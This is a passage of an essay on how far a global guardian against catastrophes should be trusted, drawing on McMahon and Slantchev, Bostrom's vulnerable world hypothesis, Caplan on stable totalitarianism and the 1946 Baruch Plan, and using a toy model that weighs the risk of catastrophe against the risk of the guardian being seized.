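The ruler runs into trouble when the general knows how serious the threat is and she doesn't. If she prepares for the small threat and faces the large one, her army has a 35 per cent chance of winning instead of 50. If she builds the army of 4 and the threat turns out to be small, the general attempts a coup. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that the danger comes more from uncertainty about threats than from the threats themselves.

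Some evidence fits this. McMahon and Slantchev cite research by Piplani and Talmadge, who found that coups are less likely during wars, though this may be because officers at the front have fewer chances to plot. Paine (2022) argues that an army can also betray a ruler by refusing to fight. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they may have little reason to save the old ruler from an uprising. McMahon and Slantchev assume in their model that the general gets nothing if the threat wins. That assumption suits a guardian against pandemics better than one that has to confront a great power, because the staff cannot strike a deal with a virus.

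The model also ends once the army has faced the threat, but a real army would still be strong afterwards and would have lost its main reason for loyalty. An agency that had expanded to fight a severe outbreak might be most dangerous in the year after the outbreak ended.

This result is only partly reassuring for a global guardian. Its staff will know far more about the threat than its board does, which is what causes trouble in the model. In most years the threat will also seem remote, and a small chance of catastrophe restrains a usurper less than an army at the border does. A second office that assesses the same dangers and reports directly to the board could help here too, because the dilemma weakens as the ruler's estimate of the threat approaches the general's.

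### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Some dangers might call for a guardian with much more reach than an army. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

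In Bostrom's main example, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. In the imagined world, secrecy would fail because other scientists would rediscover the method, and no government could confiscate all the glass. Punishment would not deter people who were willing to die. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million falls into that group, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide.

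Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as 15 per cent of humanity dying or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop people from breaking the law, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

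Preventing the easy bomb would require policing thorough enough to intercept anyone who began to build one. Bostrom imagines an extreme version in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI analyzes the recordings in real time, and officers respond to anything suspicious. Policing would do little about a weapon that gave a decisive advantage to whichever country struck first, because governments would be tempted to use it. Preventing that would require an institution able to make states disarm. Bostrom accepts that, as far as this argument goes, one dominant superpower could do this.

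He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also does not conclude that the world should, on balance, build such guardians. A despot could use the surveillance to prevent rebellion, or an intolerant majority could use it to impose its views on everyone. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, that government might never allow the experiments that would reveal something better. Even if the system were built and left switched off, it would create the means for what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

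Bostrom thinks it may be risky to wait to build a surveillance system, because building one would take years and a dangerous discovery might leave only days. Starting in calm times might also keep frightened governments from building a worse system in a crisis. That is plausible, given how quickly Congress passed the PATRIOT Act. But a frightened government could also extend a system that already existed. Bostrom would reduce the danger through structured transparency, requiring several independent parties to consent before the system could operate.

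*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is true but only moderately comforting, because a sufficiently powerful weapon would need only one user. Nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or a billion, so Bostrom suggests that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

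The economist Robin Hanson (2018) raises doubts that are harder to answer. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, he is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom himself says the case for stronger guardians is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. Nobody has a good way to estimate that probability, but the dangers of universal surveillance are well known.

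### Caplan on tyranny that lasts

Another economist, Bryan Caplan, thinks that uniting the world against catastrophe might be the greater threat. His chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) asks why the totalitarian states of the twentieth century, which tried to remake their citizens by force, did not last longer. He argues that the Soviet and Chinese systems softened because later leaders were unwilling to keep accepting the consequences of their policies, not because the policies had become impossible to sustain. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and both men stayed in power until they died.

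Those leaders had lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A totalitarian regime could shut out the rest of the world, but then it would fall behind and might eventually be too weak to resist a foreign army. A totalitarian world government would not have this problem, because there would be no other society for its officials to envy and no foreign rival to threaten it.

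Caplan doubts that better surveillance alone would make such a regime last, because the Soviet Union after Stalin already kept people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The main danger to that regime came from secret sceptics within the party. He worries more about technology that could identify those sceptics or keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

He gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 per cent if it falls to one. He admits that these figures are guesses. On Econlib (2008), he added that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility.

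Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present arrangement does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin as a democracy, and the danger was that it might later turn totalitarian, with no free country left outside it. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* similarly argues that people harmed by a world government's policies could not escape them by moving abroad.

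A weapons inspectorate among nearly two hundred independent governments is far from a world government, and it leaves Caplan's safety valve in place. But he expects such bodies to grow. He argues that an environmental agency strong enough to do its job would end up running much of its members' economic policy. A body that controlled only bomb materials would be less likely to do so, because plutonium has few everyday uses.

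Bostrom's argument conflicts with Caplan's most directly over countries that refuse to take part. Bostrom argues that if one attack could start a pandemic that killed billions, the world could not accept even a single state without reliable safeguards, however much its people valued privacy. Caplan thinks such a country might eventually bring down a tyranny that ruled everywhere else.

### The Baruch Plan

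Governments came closest to creating a guardian with overwhelming power in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, a financier and presidential adviser, presented the American plan to a United Nations commission. According to the text of his speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, license and inspect the rest, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives.

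This monopoly would have made cheating easier to recognise. No government could lawfully run a dangerous plant, so inspectors who found one would not have to work out what its owner intended. Baruch also wanted the authority to spread its plants and stocks of material around the world, which would keep any one country from hosting them all. But a government might still seize the plant on its own territory, and Baruch warned that it could then have a bomb within twelve months.

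Baruch therefore wanted swift punishment for seizing a plant, interfering with the authority, or illegally possessing a bomb or bomb material. The Security Council's permanent members would have no veto over these punishments. He based the authority on an American report that, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had largely shaped. That report had not dealt with punishment or the veto. Baruch said much less about how to restrain the authority itself, and left its limits to a future charter.

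Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, refused to give up the veto. Five days after Baruch's speech, he proposed a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, as the American ambassador Smith (1946) reported from Moscow. The two plans ordered the steps differently. Baruch's proposed authority would start to survey and take control of the world's uranium early on, but the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the whole system was working. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called Baruch's plan a device for preserving the American monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

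At the end of 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report that included Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The vote helps explain why Moscow valued its veto. With one dependable ally on the commission, it could expect to lose any vote on whether it had broken the rules, and an authority that answered to such a majority would have seemed to Moscow to be under American control.

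A fairer design might not have changed the outcome. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and four decades later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. The US Energy Department's history, OSTI's *International Control*, finds that neither side showed any inclination to change its position. The refusal is therefore weak evidence that states would reject any strong authority.

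Abolishing the veto might not have made the authority much stronger either. TIME's *The Inflexibles* remarked that a nation immoral enough to commit a major violation would probably refuse to accept its punishment. Punishing the Soviet Union could easily have meant war, so the authority would have had no more power than the coalition willing to fight for it.

### Weighing catastrophe against seizure

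A simple model with invented figures shows what a guardian's checks have to achieve. Suppose that without a guardian, the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent each year. The chance of getting through a century is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A strong guardian cuts the yearly risk of catastrophe to 0.1 per cent but adds a 0.3 per cent risk each year that someone seizes it and imposes a tyranny. Checks slow the guardian, which raises the risk of catastrophe to 0.2 per cent, but they lower the risk of seizure to 0.1 per cent.

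| Arrangement | Catastrophe, per year | Seizure, per year | Neither in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardian | 1% | 0% | 37% |
| Strong guardian | 0.1% | 0.3% | 67% |
| Strong guardian with checks | 0.2% | 0.1% | 74% |

Even an unchecked guardian is much better than no guardian in this example, and would be until the risk of seizure reached about 0.9 per cent a year. Adding checks is worthwhile if they reduce the risk of seizure by more than they increase the risk of catastrophe. These checks reduce the risk of seizure by 0.2 percentage points and increase the risk of catastrophe by 0.1. They would be worthwhile until they raised the risk of catastrophe to 0.3 per cent, three times its level under the unchecked guardian.

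Nobody knows the real rates, and plausible changes to the assumed ones reverse the result. Caplan's 25 per cent over a thousand years is roughly 0.03 per cent a year, a tenth of the seizure risk in the table. If the strong guardian's risk were that low and checks still removed two-thirds of it, the chance of avoiding both disasters would be 88 per cent without checks and 81 per cent with them. But Caplan's figure covers only tyrannies that last a thousand years, so the risk of shorter ones would be higher.

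The model also treats every seizure as permanent and as bad as a catastrophe. *Stable totalitarianism* points out that most totalitarian regimes have lasted only a few decades. People can also rebuild after a tyranny, but not after extinction. With the figures in the table, the checks are worthwhile only if a seizure is at least half as bad as a catastrophe. Someone who expected the tyranny to collapse within thirty years might prefer the unchecked guardian. Caplan suggests that an endless tyranny might be worse than extinction. He also argues that totalitarian states are bad at foreseeing disasters, because people are afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A seizure could therefore bring back some of the risk the guardian was meant to remove.

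Finally, the model counts a year as a success if it contains neither disaster, whatever else the guardian did. A worldwide surveillance system that wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each year would accuse about eight million innocent people. A guardian could also freeze the wrong bank accounts or help governments persecute exiles for a century without affecting the results in the table.

### Ways to need less power

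A guardian could have great power over one narrow subject and none over anything else. This suits nuclear weapons, because bomb material is scarce and hard to produce, so an authority that controlled it would not have to watch ordinary people. It would work badly for a pathogen that someone could make with equipment found in thousands of laboratories. The authority would need access to all of them and to their suppliers, so its subject would no longer be narrow. Even for atomic work, Baruch thought the line between dangerous and harmless activities would need constant re-examination, which would give the authority opportunities to widen its mandate.

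The guardian can act first and justify itself afterwards if its action can be undone. If inspectors suspect that a ship is carrying a stolen virus, they can hold it in port, test the cargo, and compensate the owner if they were wrong. The same rule would be disastrous for responding to a warning of nuclear attack, which could be a false alarm like the one Stanislav Petrov received in 1983. The reviewers also have to be outside the guardian's control, since a director who had just seized his agency would be unlikely to submit to their findings.

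If the guardian can only detect violations, its director has no troops to turn on anyone. Detection can be enough when a government prepares a weapon slowly and fears the response. Baruch thought another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch, which would give other governments time to act on a warning. But they also have to be willing to act. The IAEA's Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement in 1993, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Exposure also would not deter a lone attacker who expected to die.

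Requiring several states to agree before the guardian uses force protects against a rogue director or a single government that wants to attack its enemies. As with the panels that approve raids, approval should take more votes than any likely alliance has, and if machines enforce the decisions, the same states should control their software. The requirement could work well against a terrorist group with a biological weapon, because nearly every government would want to stop the group. It would not stop an arms race among the states whose agreement the guardian needed, because they would be the ones tempted to strike first and each would have reason to withhold its consent.

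None of these arrangements would work against a weapon that one person could make in a few days from ordinary materials. To stop such a weapon, a guardian would have to watch nearly everyone and act before anyone could review the evidence. That guardian could be checked only loosely, and it would resemble the government Caplan fears.

The better option is to keep such weapons from becoming easy to make. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so nobody else would need a DNA-making machine. Scientists could avoid research on enriching uranium with lasers, because the technique might make bomb material cheaper, and funders could put more money into protective work such as air filters and outbreak monitoring. He warns that such measures cover only some possible dangers and may not last. But a body that supervises a few DNA suppliers needs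 far less power than one that supervises eight billion people, and it would be much easier to check.
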